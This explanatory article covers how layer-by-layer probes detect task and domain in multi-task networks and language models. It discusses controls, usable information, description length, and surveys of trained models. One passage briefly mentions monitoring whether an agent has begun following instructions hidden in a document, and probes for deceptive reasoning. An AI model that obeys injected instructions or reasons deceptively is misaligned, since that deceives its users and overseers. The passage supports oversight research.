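# Can a network's task and domain be read from its layers? Probing for task and domain identity in multi-task networks

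## What it means for a network to encode its task or domain

A multi-task network is a neural network that performs several tasks with one set of weights. Large language models are the best-known example. The same weights can translate a sentence, complete a Python function and answer a question about cell biology. The output often fits the task and the kind of text even when the prompt names neither, so the computation must come to depend on the task somewhere between input and output. Researchers have tried to find out where in the network this happens and what form it takes.

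Their usual tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a label from the numbers inside one layer while the network's own weights stay fixed. Probes became popular in the mid-2010s, when language researchers used them to look for word classes and sentence structure, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks. Probing a network layer by layer goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who attached linear classifiers at many depths of image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. In one such network, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99% on the raw image to 31% after the last block. The deeper layers held information about the image in a form that a linear classifier could use, but they had no extra information,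 since a layer can only keep or lose what the previous one passed on. Alain and Bengio probed for the image classes the network had learned to predict, but noted that the label could be any factor, and the studies that follow use the task or the domain.

### Layers, positions and neurons

Most of these studies use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer then updates every vector. The language model in Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer*, for instance, is Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the update at layer $\ell$ in two steps:

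$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention step, Attn, moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens it can attend to and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. The feed-forward step, MLP, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and shrinks the result back to the original size. The entries of that longer list are the feed-forward neurons. The running vector at a position is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is an activation, or hidden state.

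Only attention moves information between positions, so a clue near the start of a prompt can affect the answer only if attention carries it to the position where the model produces the answer. This is why many researchers probe the last token. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a probe at layer 25 may still be able to read what layer 10 wrote, even if no component in between uses it.

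### Domain, task and format

The right output for the question "Which part of a cell makes most of its ATP?" depends on the task. On a multiple-choice exam, the right output is a letter. If the exam leaves a blank line instead, it is "the mitochondrion". If a language course asks for a Spanish translation, it is the question in Spanish, without an answer.

The domain is the kind of material the input comes from, which is biology each time. The task is the rule that leads from input to output, and it changes only in the translation exercise. The lettered options and the blank line differ in format, which is the surface layout of the prompt.

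Datasets rarely separate domain from format. If all the law questions are multiple choice and all the biology questions are open, a probe that seems to detect law may be detecting lettered options. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, had a similar problem in a pilot experiment. With full multiple-choice prompts, the activations at the last token grouped by the answer letter the model was about to give, and hardly by the question's subject. They then used the question text alone. The neurons that matter most for a text also vary with format. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compares the sets of these neurons for different kinds of text and reports more overlap within a domain than across domains, and more within a format than across formats, for every model and set size.

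### Tasks that the prompt names and tasks that it does not

Some networks receive the task as a tag in the input. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the language model T5, describes the simplest method, putting a short text prefix in front of each input, such as an instruction to translate English to German. Zhao and colleagues use longer prompts, with natural-language instructions for more than 60 datasets. The task is then trivial to decode. A probe at the tag's position can succeed before the first layer has run, and success at the last position shows only that attention copied the tag there. What later layers do with the copy may still be interesting.

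When no tag identifies the task, the network has to infer it. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) built a very small example of this in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*. Each prompt holds four strings of five tokens, each followed by an answer, and then a fifth string with no answer. In some prompts the answer is always the first token of the string, and in others it is always the last. The prompt doesn't state the rule, and the final token alone doesn't reveal it. If a probe can read the rule from the activation at that token, it is reading something the network computed by comparing the strings with their answers.

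Domain falls between these cases. A biology question usually isn't labeled "biology", but a word like "mitochondrion" indicates the subject almost as clearly, and Chinese characters leave even less to infer about the language. High probe accuracy for domain in an early layer may therefore reflect little more than vocabulary.

### Inferring the task in two steps

The standard account of the untagged case comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their example is a prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with German and Mahatma Gandhi with Indian, then breaks off after Marie Curie. The language model GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Their explanation starts from training. A document usually keeps to one hidden theme (a biography tends to go from name to nationality to occupation), so a network that predicts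 its next words well must infer the theme. The same inference then works on a list of examples. With $D$ for the examples, $x$ for the new query, $y$ for its answer and $z$ for the hidden, or latent, task:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid D)$$

The last factor corresponds to the first step and measures how strongly the examples support each task. The other factor corresponds to the second step and gives the answer that would be right if the task were $z$. The sum weights each answer by the support for its task. The formula assumes that once the task is known, the examples provide no further information about the answer.

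Suppose the two copying rules start out equally likely, and the first example is the string K M R T K with answer K. Both rules predict K, so they stay equally likely, and for the query G B S N L the formula puts half its weight on G and half on L. Now add the example P D F J Q with answer P. This rules out copying the last token, so all the weight moves to G. With noisier tasks the shift is gradual but still fast. Xie and colleagues show that the weight of a wrong task, relative to the right one, behaves like $\exp(n\,r)$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $r$ is an average log-likelihood ratio that is negative when the tasks are distinct enough. If each example is half as likely under the wrong task, ten examples cut its relative weight to about a thousandth.

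All of this concerns which answers a well-trained network should give and leaves open whether any layer holds the quantity $p(z \mid D)$. Some networks seem to hold it almost literally. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) reports that in small transformers trained from scratch, the activation was close to a weighted average of one vector per training task, with weights that tracked $p(z \mid D)$. For tasks outside the training set, the same networks relied on a different, nearly perpendicular set of directions.

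### Separate modules, or one mechanism

Suppose a probe does read the task at some layer. The network behind it could still be organised in quite different ways.

A network could consist of separate modules, so that each task depends on components the other tasks don't need. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, test for this using double dissociation, a criterion from neuroscience. It is met when damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second part does the reverse. They also point out that a part can be a direction in the activations rather than a group of neurons. Suppose one task uses the sum of two neurons' values and another uses the difference. Silencing either neuron hurts both tasks, but removing the "sum" direction from the activations hurts only the first. In some recurrent networks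 trained on several cognitive tasks, Saha and colleagues found no double dissociation between groups of neurons but a clear one between directions.

A network could also use one shared mechanism for all its tasks, with an internal signal that sets which task it performs. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found such a circuit in two-layer transformers trained on sequences of symbols from a fixed set of Markov chains. Each chain is a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. The circuit turns every neighbouring pair of symbols into a vector, averages these vectors over the sequence, and feeds the average and the current symbol to the last feed-forward block, which predicts the next symbol. The average, called a task vector, is the signal. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the average from a chain B sequence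 into a run on chain A, the network predicted the next symbol using B's probabilities.

The same architecture can also solve the task without a signal. When trained on more varied data, the networks formed an induction head, a pair of attention steps that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and predicts whatever followed them. This works on chains that were not in the training data, and the network doesn't need to identify the chain. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form of this shortcut, in which the network compares the query directly with the examples without inferring $z$. In a related case, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) trained one transformer on several families of regression problem in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. For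 three of the families, the activations overlapped heavily and the network used the same attention heads, apparently because one algorithm solves all three.

| Internal structure | Decoding the task | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | Succeeds, since different parts are active | Removing one module hurts its own task and spares the rest |
| Shared mechanism with a task signal | Succeeds from the layer where the signal forms | Removing the mechanism hurts every task; swapping the signal makes the network perform the wrong task, and perform it well |
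| Shared mechanism without a task signal | May fail; may also succeed because the inputs differ | Removing the mechanism hurts every task; there is no signal to swap |

The decoding column separates these possibilities poorly. Even a network that runs on an induction head gathers statistics of its context, and these differ between chains, so a probe might well identify the chain from them even if no component of the network does. The damage column is more informative, and its results can disagree with those from decoding. Armstrong and colleagues could decode broad academic subject areas with over 85% accuracy but found no neurons dedicated to them, although they did find neurons dedicated to languages and program code. By contrast, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the neurons most important to one cognitive domain hurt that domain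 far more than the others. Mixtures are also possible. In the small networks of *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), each task's subnetwork contained some structure shared with other tasks.

### What hangs on the answer

How much a network's internal structure matters depends on the application. A system that routes legal questions to one specialist model and code to another only needs the domain to be readable, whether or not the network itself uses that information.

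An overseer monitoring a model may want to know which task it is actually performing, for example whether an agent meant to summarise a document has started to follow instructions hidden inside it. For this more demanding use, a probe helps only if the state it reads drives the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues make this point about probes for deceptive reasoning, where a targeted intervention is needed to tell a real detection from a false alarm.

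Keeping tasks separate within a network matters during fine-tuning, the further training that adjusts a finished model. Bruijns and colleagues trained their copying networks to refuse one of their two rules and keep applying the other. In some networks, both rules used the same attention block, and the refusals spread to the rule the network was meant to keep. In others, the rules used largely different components, and the refusals spread little. All the networks had the same tasks and architecture, and all ended pretraining on an even mix of the two rules. The difference was that the networks with separate circuits had seen far more of one rule than the other early in pretraining.

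## How layer-by-layer probes work and what their scores can show

A probing study needs a trained network, a set of prompts and a label for each prompt. Suppose a researcher wants to know which layers of a 32-layer language model let a classifier tell law, biology, Spanish and program code apart. She collects 1,000 prompts from each domain, runs them through the model and saves the activations after every layer. Each prompt yields one vector per token at every layer, but an ordinary probe takes a single vector. She can use the vector of one token, usually the last, or combine the vectors of all the tokens by averaging them (mean pooling) or keeping the largest value in each coordinate (max pooling).

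She then fits a separate classifier at each layer. The probe of Alain and Bengio turns an activation $h$ into one probability per label:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Each row of $W$ holds the weights for one domain, and $b$ adds a constant for each. Softmax turns the resulting scores, one per domain, into positive numbers that add up to one. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the softmax output for the correct label. This problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

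A probe has thousands of weights per domain, so it overfits easily, and most researchers add a penalty on large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for example, adds $\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss and sets $\alpha$ on a separate development set. Researchers then score the probe on prompts it wasn't trained on, usually by accuracy or, for two labels, by AUROC, which is the chance that a random example with the label scores higher than a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Plotting the scores against the layer number gives the depth profile.

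Researchers who report a best layer should also choose it without using the test prompts, because the highest of 32 noisy scores tends to be too high. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) left out one older plot because its layers had been picked by test accuracy.

### What different classifiers can read

A probe's score can depend heavily on its classifier. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with values $x$ and $y$, and each of four kinds of prompt puts the activation at a different corner of a square.

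| Prompt | Activation $(x, y)$ | Domain: sign of $x$ | Task: sign of $y$ | Product $xy$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, answer the question | (1, 1) | + | + | + |
| Biology, translate it | (1, −1) | + | − | − |
| Law, answer the question | (−1, 1) | − | + | − |
| Law, translate it | (−1, −1) | − | − | + |

A linear probe can read the domain from $x$ and the task from $y$ without error, but it can't read the product $xy$. It would need a score $w_1x + w_2y + b$ that is positive at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The scores in each pair add up to $2b$, so $b$ would have to be both positive and negative. An MLP probe with two hidden neurons can read the product. The neurons compute $\max(0, x+y)$ and $\max(0, -x-y)$, and their sum is 2 where the product is positive and 0 where it is negative.

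In this layer, domain and task happen to have one neuron each. If we rotate the square by 45 degrees, both neurons carry a mixture of the two, but the linear probe does just as well because it can combine the neurons in any proportion. Its score therefore doesn't indicate whether domain and task have separate neurons.

Some studies use simpler classifiers. A nearest-centroid classifier averages the training activations of each domain and assigns a new prompt to the closest average. Its boundary between two domains is flat, so it is also a linear classifier, but it has nothing to tune. It fails on the product because both averages lie at (0, 0). A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training prompt. It can follow curved boundaries and gets the product right if each corner has a few training prompts. But it compares whole vectors, so a coordinate with huge values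 can outweigh all the others. For example, Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found activations of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B.

Two linear probes with similar scores may still detect different things. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) separated rhetorical questions from genuine ones in Twitter and Reddit posts. Logistic regression and a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes, found practically the same direction. Taking the difference between the two class averages gave a different direction. On the Reddit posts, its cosine similarity to the trained probes was about 0.5, yet it scored almost as well. However, the fifth of questions that each method ranked as most rhetorical had an overlap of only about 0.25, where 1 means identical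 sets. The choice of direction matters even more when researchers add it back into the network, because a direction that separates the classes well can work poorly as an intervention.

### A layer can't gain information, but a position can

With $Z$ for the domain and $h_\ell$ for all the activations at layer $\ell$, the data-processing inequality reads

$$I(Z; h_{\ell+1}) \le I(Z; h_\ell)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. A rising profile for domain therefore means easier access to the information, not more of it, as in ResNet-50. In the square example, a next layer that computed $\max(0, x+y)$ and $\max(0, -x-y)$ would make the product linearly decodable, and a linear probe there would jump from useless to perfect. The network would have done the work of the MLP probe's hidden layer.

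The inequality applies to all of a layer's positions taken together. A single position can gain information from others through attention. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) probed single tokens in the language model BERT for the type of sentence they stood in. Probes at the subject, the verb, the object and two other tokens all scored near chance (25%) at the first layer and above 90% at the second, although the sentence as a whole had contained this information from the start. Similarly, if scores at one position fall in later layers, the information may still be available at another token.

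The same inequality applies to the last step, from the final activation to the output. Probes often find the right answer on prompts where the model gives a wrong one, but this doesn't show that the output step lost the answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1, let the activation equal $Z$, and let the model score answer 0 as 0 and answer 1 as $Z - 2$. The model then always picks answer 0, even when 1 is correct. But the second score is −2 or −1 depending on $Z$, so the scores still contain the answer in full. They also trained one classifier on the final activations of Pythia-1.4B and another on its answer scores, and detected no advantage for the activations on the fully trained model's 193 errors.

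### The last token and the average of all tokens

Suppose every prompt in the four-domain study ends with "Answer:". At layer 0, before any attention, a token's vector depends only on the token itself, so the final colon has the same vector in all 4,000 prompts. A probe at that position must therefore give the same output for every prompt, and it is right for exactly one in four. This would be true of any network, however well it handles law or biology.

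Averaging gives a very different start. If $e(x_t)$ is the layer-0 vector of token $x_t$ in a prompt of $T$ tokens, the probe's score for biology is

$$w \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(x_t) + b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot e(x_t) + b$$

Applied to the input, before the network has computed anything, the probe is a word-count classifier because each word adds a fixed amount to the score, regardless of position. If "enzyme" and "mitochondrion" add to the biology score, the probe may already identify the domain at this stage.

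From the first attention step on, the colon's representation can include information from earlier words. The last-token profile therefore climbs from 25%, perhaps steeply, while the averaged profile starts high and has little room to rise. A researcher who probed the last token would report that domain emerges over the first few layers, while one who probed the average would report that it is there from the start. Both would have measured the same network correctly. Many conflicts between published depth profiles result from this choice between the last token and the average.

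If prompts end in different words or symbols, a probe at layer 0 can use whatever the last token indicates about the domain, such as a closing bracket for code. Some older models also add a vector for the token's position at layer 0. Even if every prompt ends in the same colon, the colon's vector then depends on the prompt's length, so a probe can beat chance if legal prompts are longer.

Whether the last token or pooling across tokens scores higher varies from study to study. For class-average directions, Yao and colleagues found the two about equal in early layers, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.65, but the last token ahead in deeper layers, at about 0.8. *Monkey Jump* (2026), which probed for task labels, reports 82–90% accuracy for a late token at layer 23 and 47–57% for the first token, with pooling 1 to 3 points above the late token. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM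 Activations* (2026), the last token was best for detecting environmental topics and max pooling was best for social and governance topics. Fitting a direction with one method and scoring with the other can lower the scores, as happened when *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied a direction fitted on last tokens to every token and kept the maximum.

A probe can also learn a weight for each position in the text. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), an attention probe of this kind predicted the final answer of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 87.98% accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while a plain linear probe reached 31.85%. Someone who tried only the linear probe might have wrongly concluded that the activations contained little information about the answer.

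The last token also has a drawback, because the model produces its next word there and the activation therefore reflects the coming output as well as the input. This is why activations in Armstrong and colleagues' pilot grouped by answer letter.

### Fewer examples than dimensions

Activations in the language model Qwen3-14B have 5,120 coordinates. If a researcher labels 750 prompts by tossing a coin, a linear probe can almost certainly reproduce all 750 labels. To see why, write the labels as $y_i = \pm 1$ and ask for a probe that hits each one exactly:

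$$w \cdot h_i + b = y_i \qquad (i = 1, \dots, n)$$

These are $n$ linear equations with $d + 1$ unknowns, the $d$ weights in $w$ and the constant $b$. If $n$ is at most $d + 1$ and the activations are in general position, with no coincidences such as three points on one line, a solution exists for any labels. With somewhat more examples, a solution is no longer guaranteed, but a flat boundary can still produce almost any labelling of up to about $2d$ points, or some 10,000 prompts for Qwen3-14B. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) cites this result, a 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover.

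*RAPTOR* (2026) found the same thing in real probing data. It checked small training sets from six datasets at 28 layers each, and the classes were perfectly linearly separable in 152 of the 168 cases. Accuracy on the training prompts would therefore be 100% at nearly every depth, and the layer profile would be flat and uninformative. On new prompts, the coin-toss probe's accuracy falls back to 50%.

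A low held-out score may mean only that the probe had too little data. In *Before the Choice* (2026), where activations have 5,376 coordinates, the score on one control rose from 0.394 with about 218 training examples to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. Scores that are low at every layer could therefore rise if the researcher doubled the number of prompts. Reducing the number of coordinates before training the probe also helps. Yao and colleagues kept the 64 directions along which their activations varied most, and Alain and Bengio used a fixed random subset of the features in one of their networks.

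### When every linear probe fails

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves that no linear probe achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. The result covers cross-entropy and every other loss that is convex in the probe's output.

One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all the class means coincide, the probe gives the same output at each of them, so its average loss can be no lower than that of the best constant predictor.

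For the other direction, start from the best constant guess in a two-class problem and ask whether a small change to the weights would help. With $\pi$ for the share of class 1 and $\mu_1$, $\mu_0$ for the class means, the gradient of the cross-entropy at $w = 0$ is

$$\nabla_w L = -\pi(1-\pi)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

If the means differ, a small step along $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ lowers the loss. Linear decodability in this strict sense therefore requires only that the average law and biology activations differ in any of thousands of directions. Prompt length or a formal tone could produce such a difference. Two real domains are unlikely to have identical averages at any layer after the first few, so a score slightly above chance is weak evidence of anything. The size of the score, and how much of it remains after the controls, are more informative.

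The theorem doesn't cover accuracy. In the square example, both classes of the product have their mean at (0, 0), and logistic regression predicts a probability of one half everywhere. But a rule that picks "positive" whenever $x + y > 1$ gets three of the four corners right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem doesn't cover AUROC either, because AUROC depends on how scores rank and not on their averages. Equalising the means on one sample also doesn't guarantee equal means in new data.

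A label's classes can also have equal means overall even when the label is easy to read within subgroups. Among the biology prompts alone, the product is the sign of $y$, and a linear probe reads it perfectly. Among the law prompts, the product is the opposite sign, so the two patterns cancel when the prompts are pooled. He and colleagues found a similar effect in chest X-rays. They used LEACE, the removal method of Belrose and colleagues, to equalise the mean activations of X-rays with and without a chest tube, but classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Similarly, a domain probe trained on all tasks together may miss domain information that a separate probe for each task would find.

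### Controls and what they rule out

A probe may score high on held-out data for reasons other than the one a researcher hopes for. It may have learned to predict the labels on its own, the raw input may already reveal them, or the training and test prompts may share some quirk.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can only get these tags right by memorising them word by word. The paper calls the gap between real and control accuracy selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while an MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The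 MLP was only 0.1 points better on the real tags but much better at memorising, so its score is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), probably because words are easier to recognise in the first layer. Hewitt and Liang tried several ways to make MLP probes more selective. The most popular, dropout, randomly silences inputs and neurons during training, but it did little to improve selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

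The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still treats the control as standard, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe. If an activation identifies the word, any word-based labelling is easy to learn, so control accuracy partly reflects the activation rather than the probe.

In a control task for domain probes, the random labels must be attached to something that recurs. If every prompt gets its own random label, held-out accuracy is at chance for any probe, so the control is uninformative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigned random labels by position in a chain of reasoning, because its real labels varied with position. A second control shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat this second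 control, by 0.26 to 0.28 in AUROC on average in the two models tested. For domains, the dataset is often what recurs. If 20 datasets make up four domains, a researcher can sort the same 20 into four random groups and train the probe again. If it does nearly as well on the random groups, it is recognising datasets, and perhaps nothing more general.

Probing an untrained network, which has the same architecture and input but random weights, checks how much training contributed to a probe's score. In a small image-recognition network that Alain and Bengio probed before training, random layers alone cut the probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) reports perfect probe accuracy at random initialisation in two small networks, so training could not have improved it. If a domain probe does as well on an untrained transformer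 as on a trained one, the trained one's score shows only that its layers preserve information about the input words.

Without a word-count baseline, a reader could credit the network for accuracy that vocabulary alone can produce. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities a request calls for, labelled along three dimensions. The probe got all three right for 94.02% of requests, and a word-count classifier did so for 83.26%. Word counts alone could therefore account for most of the probe's score. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probe scored 60.45% and the word-count classifier 38.64%. The probe's higher scores on both sets show that it uses more than word counts. Its drop of over 30 points suggests that it also relied on wording, though the misleading requests may be harder in other ways.

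Training and test prompts may still resemble each other too much, because a random split of one dataset puts near-copies on both sides. Ravulapalli and Chadha used different prompt templates for training, validation and testing in one of their comparisons. A stricter test uses a dataset from another source. When Yao and colleagues trained probes on tweets and tested them on Reddit posts, or the other way round, AUROC was about 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 0.8 to 0.9 for trained probes within one dataset. But when probes from the two sources were applied to the same posts, they often shared less than a fifth of their top-ranked examples. Some responded to a stance argued over several sentences, others to the phrasing of a single question. Transfer therefore rules out cues that exist in only one dataset, but it can result from two overlapping cues as well as from one shared signal.

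### Usable information and description length

Accuracy discards how confident a probe was and how hard it was to train. Two alternatives from information theory keep more of this.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to an observer with limited means. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of classifiers the observer may use, for example all linear probes. The usable information about a label $Z$ in an activation $h$ is

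$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h)$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h)$ is the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach with $h$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ the lowest it can reach without. With four equally common domains, guessing costs 2 bits per prompt. If the best linear probe gets this down to 0.5 bits, the layer holds 1.5 bits of linearly usable information. In the square example the product has 0 bits for linear probes and 1 bit for MLP probes.

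Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything the plain text does but is useless to a reader without the key. Decrypting it adds a great deal of usable information but no information in the ordinary sense. Usable information grows in the same way when probe scores rise with depth. Researchers can estimate it with little extra work from the probe's held-out cross-entropy.

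Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also count the effort. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In their online code, she sends a first small block of labels at full cost. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ possible labels and $S$ blocks, the first of which holds $n_1$ labels, the total is

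$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i \mid h_i)}$$

where $B_j$ is the $j$-th block and $q_{j-1}$ gives the probabilities from the probe trained on all the blocks before it. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe finds it early and most of the labels are cheap. If the probe has to memorise, it predicts badly for a long time and the code is long.

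Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with an MLP probe. The table gives the results for real and random tags. Sending the labels without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
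| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but the random tags took almost twice as many bits to encode. Accuracy also depended on details that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed. With one seed layer 1 scored higher than layer 2, and with another the order flipped, while the code lengths stayed well apart. Code length also distinguishes untrained networks from trained ones more clearly. When the ELMo layers above the word embeddings were left untrained, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

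Similarly, a domain probe could reach 95% accuracy at both layer 3 and layer 20 but need 2,000 training prompts at layer 3 and just 50 at layer 20. The domain would then be far more prominent in layer 20, but only a code length or a learning curve would show the difference.

### Linear and MLP probes in 25 models

Li and Subramani made the widest comparison of the two main types of probe. They tested 25 models, from BERT Base with 110 million parameters to Llama 3.1 8B, on text in six languages. At every layer, they trained a linear probe and an MLP probe with 64 hidden neurons to predict a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

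Inflection stayed easy to read at all depths, with linear accuracy between about 0.9 and 1.0 in English. Accuracy for word identity started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth in every group of models, dropping from 0.95 to 0.25 in Turkish. Li and Subramani conclude that word identity becomes increasingly non-linear in deeper layers, but their MLP results only partly support this. If word identity had only changed to a form that linear probes can't read, the MLP should have stayed accurate, but it scored only slightly higher than the linear probe. Some of the information may have left that position, or the MLP's 64 hidden neurons may be too few for so many different words. Li and Subramani also note that word identity has far more classes than inflection and that rare words cause many of the errors, so some of the gap between the two could exist because word identity is harder to classify.

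They also ran a control task that gave each word form a random label. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for word identity, which they attributed to surface correlations. A simpler explanation is that the control task also tests word identity. To predict the random label for "walked", the probe has to identify "walked", which is nearly all it needs to predict the base form. The comparison between probes is more informative, with linear probes more selective on average than MLP probes for both properties, as in Hewitt and Liang's experiment with ELMo.

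The decline isn't always steady, either. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to recover the input token itself. Accuracy was very high in the earliest layers but didn't fall smoothly with depth after that, and the paper warns against assuming that the layers move gradually from words to meaning.

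## Surveys of trained language models: where domain and task can be read

The simplest way to look for domain and task in a network is to run existing datasets through existing models and record what can be read from each layer. Such surveys cover real text and take little effort, but nobody built the datasets for this purpose, so their domains also differ in vocabulary, length and layout.

### One number per layer

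Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, a study mostly from Microsoft, surveyed Gemma-2B, Phi-3-mini, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. Their main data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. They picked 30 subjects at random and sorted the 7,358 questions into mathematics, biomedicine, law and humanities. For 5,000 of these questions, and 5,000 more from four other datasets, they took the last token's activation at every layer and reduced it to one number, the standard deviation of its entries:

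$$\sigma_\ell = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}(h_{\ell,k} - \mu_\ell)^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries and $\mu_\ell$ is their mean. For a whole domain, they pooled the entries from all its questions. They call the plot of $\sigma_\ell$ against layer number a trace.

The traces rose with depth, and questions from the same domain tended to follow similar curves. Maths and biomedicine overlapped. In Llama2-7B all the domains lay close together except law, which varied more. DeBERTa, an encoder model that reads text in both directions, showed no clear pattern.

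A single number per layer can't show much. When $\mu_\ell$ is close to zero, $\sigma_\ell$ is roughly the length of the activation vector divided by $\sqrt{d}$, so the trace doesn't depend on the vector's direction. The activations (2, −2) and (−2, 2) both have a standard deviation of 2, yet a linear probe can separate them. The overlap between maths and biomedicine, which Hipolito Garcia and colleagues attribute to a shared style of structured reasoning, therefore doesn't mean that the models represent the two alike. A few huge entries, like those Li and Subramani found in Qwen2.5-1.5B, can also dominate the standard deviation. The rise with depth has an ordinary explanation too, since every layer adds to the residual stream and the sum tends to grow.

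Differences between traces are just as hard to interpret, because prompt length could produce them. Attention averages over more tokens in a longer prompt, and an average of many varied vectors tends to have a smaller norm than an average of a few. MMLU's law questions often describe a case over several sentences, while many of its maths questions fit on one line. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues dropped queries of fewer than ten tokens but describe no other step to match the domains for length.

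A test of prompt style used twelve datasets from medicine, maths and law, with varied templates. In Phi-3-mini, the traces of datasets from the same domain differed up to about layer 16, most of all in law, and were similar after that. The template alone is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern in the later layers. But legal datasets tend to share long, formal sentences, so length and style remain possible explanations.

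The traces also changed little in versions of Phi-3-mini and Llama2-7B that others had fine-tuned for subjects such as maths, medicine, finance and law. The exception was a medical version of Llama2-7B, in which the domains overlapped more. Fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining, so we would expect this stability whether the traces reflect domain or just the size of the activations.

### Choosing a model from hidden states

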